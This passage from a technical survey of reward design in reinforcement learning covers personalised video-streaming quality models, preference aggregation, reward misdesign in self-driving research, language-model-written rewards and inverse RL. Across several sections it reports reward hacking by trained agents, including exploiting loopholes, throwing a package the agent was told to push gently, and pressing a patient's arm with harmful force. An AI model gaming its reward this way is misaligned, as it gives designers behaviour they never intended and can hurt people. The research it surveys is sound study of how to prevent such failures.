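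Duanmu and colleagues also measured how sensitive each rater was to each fault, by subtracting the rater's average score for sessions with the fault from their average for sessions without it. This removes the effect of someone who rates everything 20 points too high. Low picture quality lowered scores more than changes in quality did for about 90% of raters, and the reverse was true for the other 10%. The exact split depends on where the researchers drew the line between low and high quality, but no single penalty for quality changes suits both groups.

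A rater who uses a wider range of scores will look more sensitive to every fault. To check for this, *Enabling Personalized Video Quality Optimization with VidHoc* (Zhang, Schmitt and colleagues, 2022) compared pairs of SQoE-IV raters. In 63.2% of pairs, one person was more sensitive to stalls and the other to low bitrate, which a wider range of scores can't explain. Random error could explain much of it, since about half of all pairs would show this pattern if everyone had the same tastes and the measurements were noisy. Across three datasets, a one-second stall lowered the QoE rating by 2% to 51%, depending on the user.

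Users' actions can show how they differ without the use of rating scales. Janowski et al. recorded when viewers pressed a button because of poor video quality, and found that each viewer had their own threshold. A demanding group pressed it when quality fell below a level between "good" and "excellent", while a relaxed group waited until it was between "fair" and "good". Viewing logs also show that users differ in how well they tolerate stalls. *Towards User-level QoE* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) personalises streaming on the video platform Kuaishou.

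### Personal weights and atypical viewers

If people rank sessions differently, the direct fix is to give each person their own weights. In *Adaptive Bitrate with User-level QoE Preference for Video Streaming*, Zuo, Yang and colleagues (2022) studied 90 people and concluded that the average user doesn't represent them all. Their system, Ruyi, predicts how each available bitrate would affect the quality measures, then picks the bitrate that scores best under the viewer's weights. Ruyi uses the weights only in the last step, so it doesn't need retraining for a new viewer. In simulation, it raised QoE for every user, by up to 65.22%. Participants in a live test also gave Ruyi the highest ratings, which is more persuasive because the ratings came from real viewers.

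Users furthest from the average should gain the most from personalization. *Empowerment of Atypical Viewers via Low-Effort Personalized Modeling of Video Streaming Quality* (Peroni, Gorinsky and colleagues, 2023) defines atypical viewers as the 10% whose perception of quality is furthest from the median. In the study, 120 people each rated 120 eight-second clips. The average rater's median score was 61 out of 100. Of the 12 atypical raters, six had medians below 39 and six had medians of 80 or more.

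Their method, iQoE, fits a personal model to 50 of a viewer's scores, which take about 22 minutes to collect. It picks the first ten clips at random and chooses the rest to cover a wide range of conditions and likely scores. On 30 other clips, the best of ten one-size-fits-all models had errors at least 1.42 times as large as iQoE's on average, and at least 1.85 times as large for atypical raters. Part of this advantage comes from iQoE's design, since even when the researchers trained the existing models on each person's own scores, the best of them had errors about 1.3 times as large as iQoE's.

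These tests don't separate differences in taste from differences in how raters use the scale. A rater might give every session 25 points more than the average rater does. A shared model would then be 25 points too low every time, and a personal model would remove that error. But both models would rank all sessions the same way, so an ABR agent would choose the same bitrates with either. Predicting an atypical viewer's scores more accurately therefore doesn't show that this viewer needs different streaming.

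Peroni and colleagues also tried grouping similar viewers. They sorted 128 raters by median score and put one atypical rater into smaller and smaller groups. No group's model matched iQoE until the group contained only that rater. They tested only one person this way, and grouping people by what they are sensitive to, rather than by median score, might work better.

### The same viewer at different times

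A rater's scores drift more than their rankings do. Jiang and colleagues found that an SQoE-IV rater could give the same clip very different scores in different sittings, yet most comparisons between clips came out the same way. Two of Peroni's raters repeated their whole test 20 days later, and their new scores correlated with the old ones at more than 0.81 and 0.73. A viewer whose scores fall from one week to the next may only be using the scale differently.

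Circumstances can change a person's priorities even if their general tastes are stable. The football clip that Zhang and colleagues tested showed how much the timing of a stall matters. The device may matter too. In SQoE-IV, stalls lowered ratings about 10% more on phones than on monitors and 18% more than on large televisions, although different people used each device. A designer can add the scene and the device to the state and keep a single formula for everyone, but may still need personal weights because people also react differently to timing. Duanmu and colleagues found that 60% of raters were affected more by poor quality at the end of a clip than at the start.

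### Majority or mean

Suppose ten viewers rate two sessions. Six give session X 70 and session Y 60, while four give X 10 and Y 80. Which session is better depends on how the designer combines the ratings:

| Rule | X | Y | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of viewers who prefer it | 6 | 4 | X |
| Mean rating | 46 | 68 | Y |
| Median rating | 70 | 60 | X |
| Lowest rating | 10 | 60 | Y |

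More measurements of the video wouldn't settle this. The majority rule ignores how strongly people feel, so the four viewers who hate X count the same as if they only slightly disliked it. The mean gives their 70-point gap seven times the weight of a 10-point gap. That is reasonable if a point means the same thing to everybody, but the SQoE-IV ratings give reason to doubt that it does.

Correcting for differences in how viewers use the rating scale can change the winner. If the designer rescales each viewer's ratings so that their worst session gets 0 and their best gets 100, the mean becomes 60 for X and 40 for Y. Rescaling removes the strength of the four viewers' dislike along with any bias. It does less damage when each person has rated hundreds of sessions, because a small preference stays small compared with their full range. But it still gives everyone the same range, including people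 who barely notice any of the faults.

A designer who fits a formula to mean opinion scores is choosing whose experience counts, starting with who is on the panel. Peroni and colleagues point out that standard test methods deliberately exclude people whose ratings are systematically shifted or inverted, and a shared formula may serve these people worst.

### What a reward fitted to comparisons maximises

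Asking people which of two sessions they prefer avoids the problem of rating scales. The usual way to turn the answers into a reward is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each option a number u and assumes that

P(a beats b) = e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b))

The fitting procedure picks the values of u that make the observed choices most likely, treating all the answers as noisy reports of one set of preferences. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, ask what happens when the answers come from people who disagree. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the answers but is missing from the model's input, such as who is answering.

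They prove that the fitted reward ranks options by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the average share of comparisons it wins against the others. This happens because the best fit makes each option's predicted number of wins equal its actual number, apart from a small correction that keeps the u values from growing too large. An option with a higher u has more predicted wins, so the order of the u values must match the order of the actual wins. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) traces the equality between predicted and actual wins back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

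Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with three options, which have these values to different users:

| Share of users | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |

A has the highest mean value, at 6, compared with 2.8 for B and 2 for C. A majority also prefers A to each of the others. But the fitted reward ranks B first, because A wins 60% of its comparisons while B wins 65% on average (40% against A and 90% against C). If the designer dropped C from the data, A would rank first with 60%. The choice of which options to compare can therefore decide the result.

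The rule also gives people a reason to lie. If the 60% who love A claim to prefer C to B, B's average falls to 35% and C's rises to 55%, so A wins with 60%.

Comparisons may not contain enough information to learn a reward that ranks options by their mean value. In the example with ten viewers, suppose the four who prefer Y had rated X 55 and Y 60. X would now have the higher mean, 64 to 60, but every viewer would still make the same choice between X and Y. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method of learning from comparisons alone can always recover the order of the means, even with unlimited data. This is the harmful kind of non-identifiability, because rewards that fit the same comparisons favour different options.

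The Borda count can be a reasonable rule. If hidden context affects every option in the same random way, it gives the same order as the mean. In general, it replaces each person's value for an option with that option's percentile in their ranking. This protects the majority from a few people with extreme preferences, but it can fail a minority with a serious need. In one of the paper's examples, an advice chatbot for students learns to leave out information about grants for low-income students, because most of its users have high incomes and would rather read about something else.

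The Borda count can choose an option whose average value is below that of the best option. How far below it can be depends on β, which measures how reliably people choose the option worth more to them. If values run from 0 to 1 and β is 10, a person picks the better of two options half a point apart over 99% of the time. Under these conditions, *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) proves that the best option is worth at most about 25 times as much on average as the Borda winner. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) lowers this bound to about 10, which is close to the smallest possible when β is large. These bounds describe the worst case, and typical losses may be much smaller.

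The Borda result assumes unlimited comparisons, spread evenly over all pairs, and a reward that can take any value for each option. A weighted sum like the video formula is less flexible. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) describes proofs that the best linear fit to the comparisons can rank option b above option a even when everyone prefers a, which no Borda count would do.

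### Learning a distribution of rewards

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a range of values for each option instead of a single number, which they call distributional preference learning. One version gives each option a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and predicts that a beats b with probability

Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large σ marks an option that people disagree about. Unlike ordinary uncertainty, it doesn't shrink to zero as more data arrive.

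They tested the method on comparisons of chatbot responses. Half of the raters' choices were about which response was more helpful and half about which was less harmful, but the model's data didn't label which was which. The method detected a conflict in the mixed data, where differences between the responses themselves explained 53% of the variation in value, compared with 89% for the helpfulness data alone and 77% for the harmlessness data alone.

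The distribution can also make a system more cautious. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data preferred the harmful response for 25.1% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving one. A distributional model that scored each response near the bottom of its range preferred the harmful response for 13.4%, with a small loss of accuracy on helpfulness (66.2% instead of 68.2%). When the same model used the middle of the range, the figure rose to 32.1%, worse than the ordinary model, so the improvement came from the cautious scoring rule.

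Someone still has to choose that rule. Scoring by the bottom of the range protects the people who like an option least, and picks session Y in the example with ten viewers. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) connects this to an old dispute over whether to maximise average welfare or protect minorities from harm. The proof that comparisons can't always recover the means also applies to distributional methods. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) adds rough quality labels to the comparisons to help identify the distribution.

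### The case for one shared formula

A shared formula is simpler to build and check because engineers can train one policy, test it and explain what it optimises. With personal formulas, a fault may affect only a few users and take longer to find. Ruyi avoids training a separate policy for each viewer, but it still has to learn each viewer's weights.

Learning those weights takes data that most users won't provide. Suppose the right penalty for a stall varies between viewers with a standard deviation of 1 point, and an estimate based on n ratings from one viewer has a typical error of 4/√n points. With four ratings the error is 2 points, so the population average is a better guess for most people. The personal estimate becomes the better guess only after 16 ratings. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a compromise: the system learns a few reward functions from everybody's data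 and treats each person as a mixture of them. A new user then only has to provide enough feedback to set the mixture. Peroni and colleagues suggest making personalisation optional, so that anyone who doesn't want to spend 22 minutes rating clips keeps the shared model.

Personal formulas are also hard to compare. Doubling one viewer's reward doesn't change the best policy for that viewer alone, but it matters when a system adds up rewards across viewers. Suppose two people share 6 megabits per second and each values a bitrate b at √b. The total reward is highest when each gets 3. If the first person's formula is instead 2√b, perhaps only because that person uses a wider range of scores, the total is highest when the first person gets 4.8 and the second gets 1.2.

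Equal treatment is a strong argument for a shared formula when users compete for capacity, because users then can't gain by exaggerating their preferences. *Q2oE* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) treats fairness and personal preference as two goals to balance in that setting. The argument is much weaker when each viewer has their own connection, because one viewer's personal weights don't reduce anyone else's capacity. A shared formula also gives equal measurements equal scores, even when the viewers' experiences differ. If it suits the 90% of viewers who mind low quality more than changes in quality, the other 10% get the changes they dislike in session after session.

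## Writing rewards more carefully

Disagreement among users makes a reward hard to write, but many published reward functions fail even where almost everyone agrees. One response is to treat these failures as ordinary design errors. DeepMind (2020) took this view of agents that exploit loopholes, blaming a misspecified task rather than a flaw in the learning algorithm. If that is right, designers could prevent many failures by writing rewards more carefully.

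Knox, Allievi and colleagues develop this position in detail in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (2023). They dislike the term "reward hacking" because it blames the agent for correctly optimising a flawed reward. They also point out that the standard textbook on reinforcement learning has only four paragraphs on how to design a reward when no performance measure exists yet.

### Eight checks on rewards for driving

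Knox and colleagues surveyed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars, most of them from leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They examined ten in detail, usually writing to the authors for missing information, and developed eight checks for reward functions. A reward function that fails any of the first five checks in this table has a problem, while failing any of the last three is only a warning.

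| Check | Sign of trouble | Papers with the problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe shaping | The reward encourages behaviour that usually helps, such as staying near the centre of the lane, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same | 13 of 19 used shaping, and none of the eight examined in detail gave a guarantee |
| Preference order | The reward ranks two trips differently from almost everyone | 7 of 9 |
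| Risk | The reward tolerates more crashes than people would | 9 of 9 |
| Loopholes | The trained agent behaves badly in a way the reward encourages | One known case, a racing car that kept to the centre of the track |
| Missing attributes | The reward leaves out something that matters, such as passenger comfort | 10 of 10 |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms count the same outcome | No count |
| Trial and error | The designer tuned the reward until one agent behaved well | 8 of the 8 whose authors described their process |
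| Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the reward, the discount factor, the time step or the rules for ending a run | 9 of 10 |

Knox and colleagues acknowledge that some of these counts are subjective. The count of missing attributes, for example, relies on their own list of what a driving reward should cover. The results on preference order and risk come from arithmetic and are harder to dispute.

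### The price of a crash

To check whether a reward function ranks outcomes correctly, Knox and colleagues compared leaving the car parked with a trip that goes well until the car crashes halfway. Suppose the reward is +1 for every kilometre and −100 for a crash. On a 10-kilometre trip, the crash scores 5 − 100 = −95, which is correctly below the 0 for staying parked. On a 300-kilometre trip, it scores 150 − 100 = 50, so the reward ranks a trip that is certain to end in a crash above not driving at all.

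The check on risk uses a gamble between a successful trip, with probability p, and a crash halfway. For the 10-kilometre trip, driving scores the same as staying parked when

10p − 95(1 − p) = 0

This gives p ≈ 0.905, or 9.5 successful trips for every crash. The successful trips cover 95 kilometres and the failed one covers 5, so a car that crashes once every 100 kilometres scores the same as one that stays parked, and a car that crashes less often scores higher.

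Someone who drove 15,000 kilometres a year at that rate would crash 150 times. Knox and colleagues compared the published rewards with crashes that US police recorded among drivers aged 16 and 17, the age group with the fewest kilometres per crash. To estimate the rate for drunk drivers of that age, they multiplied the risk by 37. Even the strictest of the nine rewards would approve of a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenagers, which is about 74,000 times as often as teenagers in general. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply.)

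If the car earns +1 per kilometre, a designer who wants it to stay parked unless it can average a million kilometres per crash should set the crash penalty at a million. The objection is that an untrained agent crashes constantly, so with such a penalty it may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

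The same check works on the video formula. In Pensieve's linear version, the smooth session at 1.85 megabits per second scores 18.5, while the sharper one at 2.85 scores 28.5 without a stall and 15.6 with its three-second stall. The two options are equal when the chance of that stall is about 78%, so the formula scores the sharper picture higher on average even if it stalls for three seconds three times out of four. A designer can judge this trade-off more easily than the bare number μ = 4.3. But people don't broadly agree about the stall as they do about crashing a car, so the designer still has to find out whether viewers would accept it.

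### How experts write rewards

In Knox's survey, every author who described how they designed their rewards had used trial and error. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* and found that 92% had designed their latest reward function this way, by training an agent, watching the result, adjusting the reward and repeating.

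They then asked 30 experts to train the best agent they could for a simple task called Hungry Thirsty. The agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another, and the goal is to spend as many of 200 steps as possible not hungry. The agent is hungry unless it ate on the previous step. It can't eat while thirsty, and at every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Each expert chose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward function. The reward function is only four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

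Most of the experts (68%) overfitted the reward to their algorithm or settings, meaning that some other reward function would have done worse in their setup but better over a wider range of setups. Booth and colleagues also compared 5,196 reward functions under different discount factors, learning rates and algorithms, and the rankings in one setup were largely uncorrelated with those in another. Some rewards worked well with a discount factor of 0.8 but badly with 0.99. An engineer who replaces the learning algorithm may therefore need a new reward function, even though the users still want the same thing.

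More seriously, 53% of the experts wrote a reward function whose best policy did not do the task. Booth and colleagues say some of these errors arose because the experts tended to grade each situation by how good it was, overlooking that the agent maximises the sum of the grades over time.

For example, suppose a designer gives an agent 1 point per step when it is neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.8 when it is only hungry, and 0 when it is thirsty. The best policy under this reward is to stay hungry for all 200 steps, even though the values look sensible as grades. An agent that stands at the water and keeps drinking earns about 0.72 points per step without ever eating. An agent that goes to eat has to walk back to the water whenever it gets thirsty, earning nothing on the way, so it averages less than 0.7 even if the food is only three moves from the water.

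These experts knew exactly what the task was, so ambiguity can't explain their errors. This is good evidence that better practice would help. Knox and colleagues would still allow some trial and error when the designer is tuning a shaping reward kept separate from the true one, or when watching an agent changes the designer's mind about what the task should be.

### Comparing a reward with a person's rankings

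Training an agent to test every draft is slow, and it encourages overfitting to that agent. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a test that needs no training. A person ranks some trajectories, meaning complete runs of the system, and the designer ranks the same trajectories by their return under the draft reward. The trajectory alignment coefficient measures how well the two rankings agree:

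σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The coefficient is 1 for perfect agreement and −1 for exactly opposite rankings.

In one example, a successful drive returns 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash returns 4 on average, so the reward ranks it above staying parked. Someone who would rather stay parked disagrees with the reward on one of the six pairs of options, which gives a coefficient of (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. A reward that only swapped two almost equally good trips would also get 0.67, because the coefficient counts every disagreement equally, however much it matters.

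Muslimani and colleagues prove that positive scaling and potential-based shaping do not change the coefficient if all the trajectories start from the same situation or the same mix of situations.

In a test of the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, 11 practitioners selected reward functions for Hungry Thirsty. They picked functions that produced good policies 41% more often when they had the coefficient than when they saw only the reward functions. It also cut their perceived workload by a factor of 1.5, and 82% of them preferred to have it. A follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), tested the harder task of tuning a reward by hand. With the coefficient, the final policies succeeded more often and perceived workload was 30% lower, but participants still revised their designs about 40 times.

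Even a perfect coefficient may not determine the weights. Suppose a viewer compares three sessions of ten pieces each and ranks 2.85 megabits per second without a stall first, 2.85 with a three-second stall second, and 1.85 without a stall third. On the linear scale, every stall penalty between 0 and 3.33 reproduces this ranking and gets a coefficient of 1. To narrow the range, the designer has to ask the viewer to rank different sessions.

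### Deriving terms and narrowing weights

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) describes a way to choose those questions. Before writing a formula, the designer lists objectives and keeps asking why each one matters until they reach something that matters for its own sake. For example, "avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" are both about saving time, and "avoid tolls" is about saving money. The designer then finds at least one measurable outcome for each of these fundamental objectives, such as the length of the trip in seconds.

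This makes a designer less likely to treat a means as an end, for example by penalising lane changes. The hard part is finding good measurements. In their own example, Shi and Knox measure collision avoidance by peak acceleration or jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes), but this would also penalise a car for braking hard to prevent a collision.

The resulting list is often longer than necessary, because some outcomes cause others. The designer draws a graph of causes and effects and estimates the effort needed to measure each outcome. The reward covers an outcome if it includes that outcome or covers everything that causes it. For example, fuel and tolls might determine the total cost of a trip. If measuring fuel takes 2 units of effort, tolls 1 and the total 4, the easiest way to cover the total is to include fuel and tolls, which takes 3 units. In larger graphs, a standard network-flow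 algorithm finds the set that takes the least effort to measure.

Covering an outcome in this sense doesn't guarantee that the reward can express it. Download time D and buffer B determine the length of a stall, max(D − B, 0), but no weighted sum of D and B equals it. Shi and Knox use weighted sums throughout, so the designer would have to notice the problem and include the stall itself.

The last step is to set the weights by asking for preferences. Let the reward for a video session be a × quality − b × stall seconds, where quality is the sum of the bitrates of the pieces and neither weight is negative. Doubling both weights changes nothing, so we can require that a + b = 1. At the start, b could be anything from 0 to 1. Each question offers a viewer some extra quality in exchange for some extra stalling:

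| Extra quality | Extra stall | Viewer's answer | What it implies | Range left for b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 s | No | b > a | 0.5 to 1 |
| 3 | 1 s | Yes | b < 3a | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 5 | 3 s | No | 3b > 5a | 0.625 to 0.75 |

On a graph with a and b as its axes, each answer rules out all the weights on one side of a straight line through the origin. Every question in the table splits the remaining range in half. The ratio b/a, which is μ in the video formula, now lies between 1.67 and 3.

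That is enough to choose between the sharper session with a three-second stall and the smooth one, because they tie at μ = 3.33 and the sharper one scores higher at every remaining weight. It isn't enough if a two-second stall would add 5 points of quality, because the tie is then at 2.5 and the remaining weights fall on both sides of it. The designer needs only a range narrow enough that every weight in it gives the same result for each choice the agent will face.

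With more weights, each answer rules out the combinations of weights on one side of a flat surface instead of a line. If each question cuts through the middle of the remaining combinations, the number of questions grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights and to the logarithm of the precision required. Because the questions are hypothetical, software can construct the most useful comparison each time and skip any that earlier answers have settled.

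Shi and Knox see it as an advantage that the answers can therefore never conflict, but this also hides mistakes. Suppose a viewer's true b is 0.45 and they answer the first question wrongly. The range becomes 0.5 to 1, which excludes the true value, and correct answers to all later questions can only push the estimate down towards 0.5. A few repeated or overlapping questions would reveal such errors but make the interview longer. Shi and Knox report no experiments, so they give no evidence of how consistently people answer.

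### Asking about imagined outcomes

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, September 2026) uses similar questions where running an agent just to see what it does would be expensive or dangerous. Its method, EARS, starts with a conversation between two language models, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator. The models use a description of the task and of what the system can observe to choose a few measurable features, write code to compute them, and guess the range of each. For setting pandemic rules, the features might be the share of people in critical condition, the strictness of the rules and hospital capacity.

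EARS then creates outcomes by picking random values within those ranges. From many candidate pairs, it chooses the one on which the remaining reward functions disagree most. The two outcomes differ in at most two features, which should make them easier to compare. A person or a language model picks the better one, and EARS fits the weights to the answers.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this in the pandemic, glucose and traffic simulators that Pan and colleagues had used, with two different "true" rewards in each. They compared it with simply giving a language model a written description of the objectives and asking for a reward function. In one set of tests, a language model read the same description and answered EARS's questions, so both methods had the same information. These are average alignment coefficients with the true reward over three runs:

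| True reward | Model writes the reward directly | EARS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Glucose, health first | 0.27 | 0.85 |
| Glucose, treatment cost and risk of death first | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Traffic, average speed only | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Traffic, speed balanced against safe distances | 0.27 | about 0 |

Asking about specific trade-offs helped a lot in the first case and failed in the last. More detailed instructions didn't reliably help the model that wrote rewards directly. For the glucose reward that puts health first, the researchers also tried a description written by a model that had read the true reward's code, and the coefficient was 0.21.

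No people answered questions in any of these tests. When the answers came from the true reward, EARS used 1,000 comparisons, or 2,000 if the answers were noisy, which is a lot to ask of a person. Some of the imagined outcomes may also be physically impossible, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say it is still unclear whether people can judge them sensibly.

### Language models as reward designers

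Letting a language model write the whole reward function became its own research field after the 2023 system Eureka. Eureka gives the model a task and the simulator's source code, and the model writes several reward functions. Eureka trains an agent on each and keeps the function whose agent does best on a separate measure of success. It then shows the model statistics from training and asks for improved versions. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) reports that Eureka's rewards outperformed those of human experts on most of its tasks.

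Automated reward design is still trial and error. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (October 2026) shows how much drafts of a reward function can vary. In one run of Eureka on a task where a robot had to press a button, agents trained on the eight first drafts had success rates from 0% to 89%.

Eureka gets only numerical feedback, so it can't tell apart behaviours that produce similar numbers. On one task, a simulated humanoid had to push a package gently to a target, and Eureka's agent threw it there. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) adds a model that watches videos of each trained agent. The system splits the instruction into subtasks, scores each one from the video, describes what went wrong and revises the reward code.

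On the package task, an early agent always delivered the package but did it by leaning on the box with its torso. The Reward Design Agent detected the weak hand contact and changed the code so that pushing the box forward earned no reward unless both hands were touching it. Alignment with the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68 over the run. Across four humanoid tasks, average alignment was 0.70 for the Reward Design Agent, 0.47 for Eureka and 0.25 for the benchmark's hand-written rewards. The Reward Design Agent's success rate was 0.42, slightly below Eureka's and far above the 0.08 for the hand-written rewards. On 12 simpler tasks with a robot arm, the Reward Design Agent and Eureka were much closer in alignment, at 0.95 and 0.87.

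Another language model graded the alignment, again from videos, so these figures depend on what it can see in them. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* gives reasons for caution. Two of its authors rated how fully agents had completed their tasks, and on robot-arm tasks their ratings correlated with the benchmark's score at 0.78. The correlation was only 0.36 for robots that assist patients and 0.26 for humanoids, where success depends on things like force and speed that are hard to judge from a video. One robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch while at times pressing on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain.

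The paper also compared six published systems and tested 30 design variations. Only four clearly helped, and these were simple changes, such as summarising the feedback or keeping the version of the agent that earned the highest reward during training. The researchers suspect that further rounds help less and less because most of these rewards are weighted sums and later rounds mainly adjust the coefficients.

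*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found that the two most common faults in drafts that didn't work were misreading the simulator's interface and "reward flooding", in which small, frequent rewards outweigh the reward for reaching the goal. In one task, an agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. A model gave it 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent walked in circles, succeeding only about 5% of the time. The bonus in Murphy's column of cells had the same error.

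The proposed remedy is to run a short training test, diagnose the fault and ask the model to correct it. On the key-and-door task, success was 2.3% with only the original sparse reward, 58.3% with a single draft from the model and 97.6% after correction. A hand-written reward reached 100%. On a corridor task, the corrected rewards reached 86.7% and the hand-written one only 29.2%, so neither people nor models wrote better rewards on every task.

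Much of the gain seems to come from telling the model about common mistakes. When Wang and colleagues gave the model the same warnings and a full description of the interface for its first draft, later corrections helped in some combinations of model and task but not others. None of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

### What counts as success

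Eureka can choose between drafts only because a person has already defined success. Success is easy to define for pressing a button. It is harder for video, where someone would have to decide whether a sharp session with a three-second stall is more successful than a smooth one with a worse picture. Any measure that ranks those two sessions already contains the trade-off the reward was supposed to express.

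Leaving out the measure of success also causes trouble. Wang and colleagues' diagnosis flags a reward as suspicious when the agent earns a lot of it but rarely succeeds. They tried it on simulated running, but the benchmark doesn't define success for that task, so the software recorded a success rate of zero every time. As a result, the model kept receiving warnings about reward hacking and removed parts of the reward that had been working.

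Even a careful measure can be exploited. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested the benchmark rewards for humanoid walking and crawling with two simple scripts. One hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both scored about as well as the best trained agents. The paper's two raters also judged all nine high-scoring trained agents unnatural. They agreed much less about what is natural on other tasks, so adding "natural" to the measure would require deciding whose judgement to use.

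Cardenoso and Caarls have the language model create the measure of success from a written description of the system and its objective. Their system matched or beat Eureka, although its average draft failed and they needed several runs to find good ones. This saves work when the description specifies what good performance is. If a streaming company writes only that it wants sharp video with few stalls, the model has to make up a weighting between the two, and the engineers may not notice. They could put the weighting in the description, but they would first have to know it, which was the original difficulty.

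Models can therefore take over most of the coding and testing, and they avoid some mistakes that human experts make. But they can't fill gaps in the designer's knowledge of users unless the process collects new information from those users. Preference questions collect it if the users themselves answer. A language model answering for them can apply the description more consistently, but three answers from a particular viewer are better evidence of the right μ for that viewer than a thousand from the model.

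## Inferring rewards from behaviour

A designer can watch what viewers choose instead of asking which trade-offs they would accept. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from demonstrations, which are records of someone's states and actions, and infers a reward function that explains them. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) use driving as their main example. They write that they can drive competently but don't believe they could confidently specify a reward function for driving well. People also teach teenagers to drive by demonstrating rather than by writing out a reward function.

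Most IRL methods propose a reward function, find the behaviour it implies, compare that behaviour with the demonstrations and revise the reward. They repeat these steps until the behaviour matches the demonstrations closely enough.

### The maximum-margin method

Abbeel and Ng assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state. The designer chooses the features and the algorithm finds the weights w. For any policy, let μ be the list of average discounted totals of each feature that the policy collects. The policy's expected return is then w·μ, meaning each total times its weight, added up. If μ_E is the list for the expert, estimated from the demonstrations, each round of the loop solves this problem:

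maximise t, subject to w·μ_E ≥ w·μⱼ + t for every earlier policy j, and ‖w‖ ≤ 1

The solution is the set of weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin, t. The limit on the length of w stops the algorithm from raising the margin by scaling up the weights. The algorithm then uses ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy for these weights, and adds that policy to the list for the next round.

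We can run the loop on the streaming example, where the choices were 1.5 megabits per second without a stall, 3 without a stall, and 6 with a two-second stall. Suppose a viewer sets the quality by hand and always picks 3. The features are the bitrate and the seconds of stalling, so μ_E is (3, 0) if we ignore the effect on later pieces. The algorithm starts with a policy that always picks 6, for which μ is (6, 2).

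In the first round, the best weights are −0.83 for each megabit per second and −0.55 for each second of stalling. This reward penalises a sharper picture because the algorithm has so far compared the viewer's choice only with (6, 2). The best policy under it picks the lowest bitrate, (1.5, 0). In the second round, the viewer's choice has to score higher than both policies, and the weights become 0.41 and −0.91. A second of stalling now lowers the reward by as much as an extra 2.25 megabits per second raises it. The best policy under these weights picks 3 megabits per second, as the viewer does, so the margin falls to zero and the loop ends.

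Abbeel and Ng prove that the loop always ends and yields a policy that does nearly as well as the expert, as measured by the expert's own unknown reward. If the feature totals of two policies differ by at most ε, their returns differ by at most ε for every w of length 1 or less, including the expert's. The guarantee can require a lot of data. To come within 0.5 of the expert's return with 95% confidence, their formula requires about 48,000 demonstrations when there are ten features, a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, although fewer may be enough in practice.

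The guarantee covers the policy, not the weights. In the streaming example, any stall penalty above 1.5 would have explained the viewer's choices equally well, and the algorithm stopped at 2.25 only because of where it started and how it defines the margin.

### The maximum-entropy method

Real people are less consistent. Suppose the viewer picks 3 megabits per second 80% of the time, 6 with the stall 15% of the time, and 1.5 the remaining 5%. All three choices are optimal only if both weights are zero.

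Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, handle this by giving every possible path a probability. In an environment without randomness, the formula is

P(ζ | θ) = e^(θ·f(ζ)) / Z(θ)

Here ζ is a path, f(ζ) is its list of feature totals, θ is the list of weights, and Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and a path becomes exponentially more likely as its reward rises. Many distributions over paths match the demonstrations' average features. This one has the highest entropy, so it adds no preference among paths beyond what the match requires.

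To fit the weights, the algorithm compares the average features in the demonstrations with those the model predicts. With both weights at zero, the model gives each of the three options a probability of one third and predicts an average of 0.67 seconds of stalling. The viewer's average is 0.3, so the algorithm starts penalising stalls. It settles on weights of 1.85 for each megabit per second and −3.61 for each second of stalling, which reproduce the 80%, 15% and 5% exactly. A second of stalling then lowers the reward as much as losing 1.95 megabits per second. The consistent viewer's choices fit any penalty above 1.5, while this viewer's lapses narrow it to one value, provided that they follow the formula.

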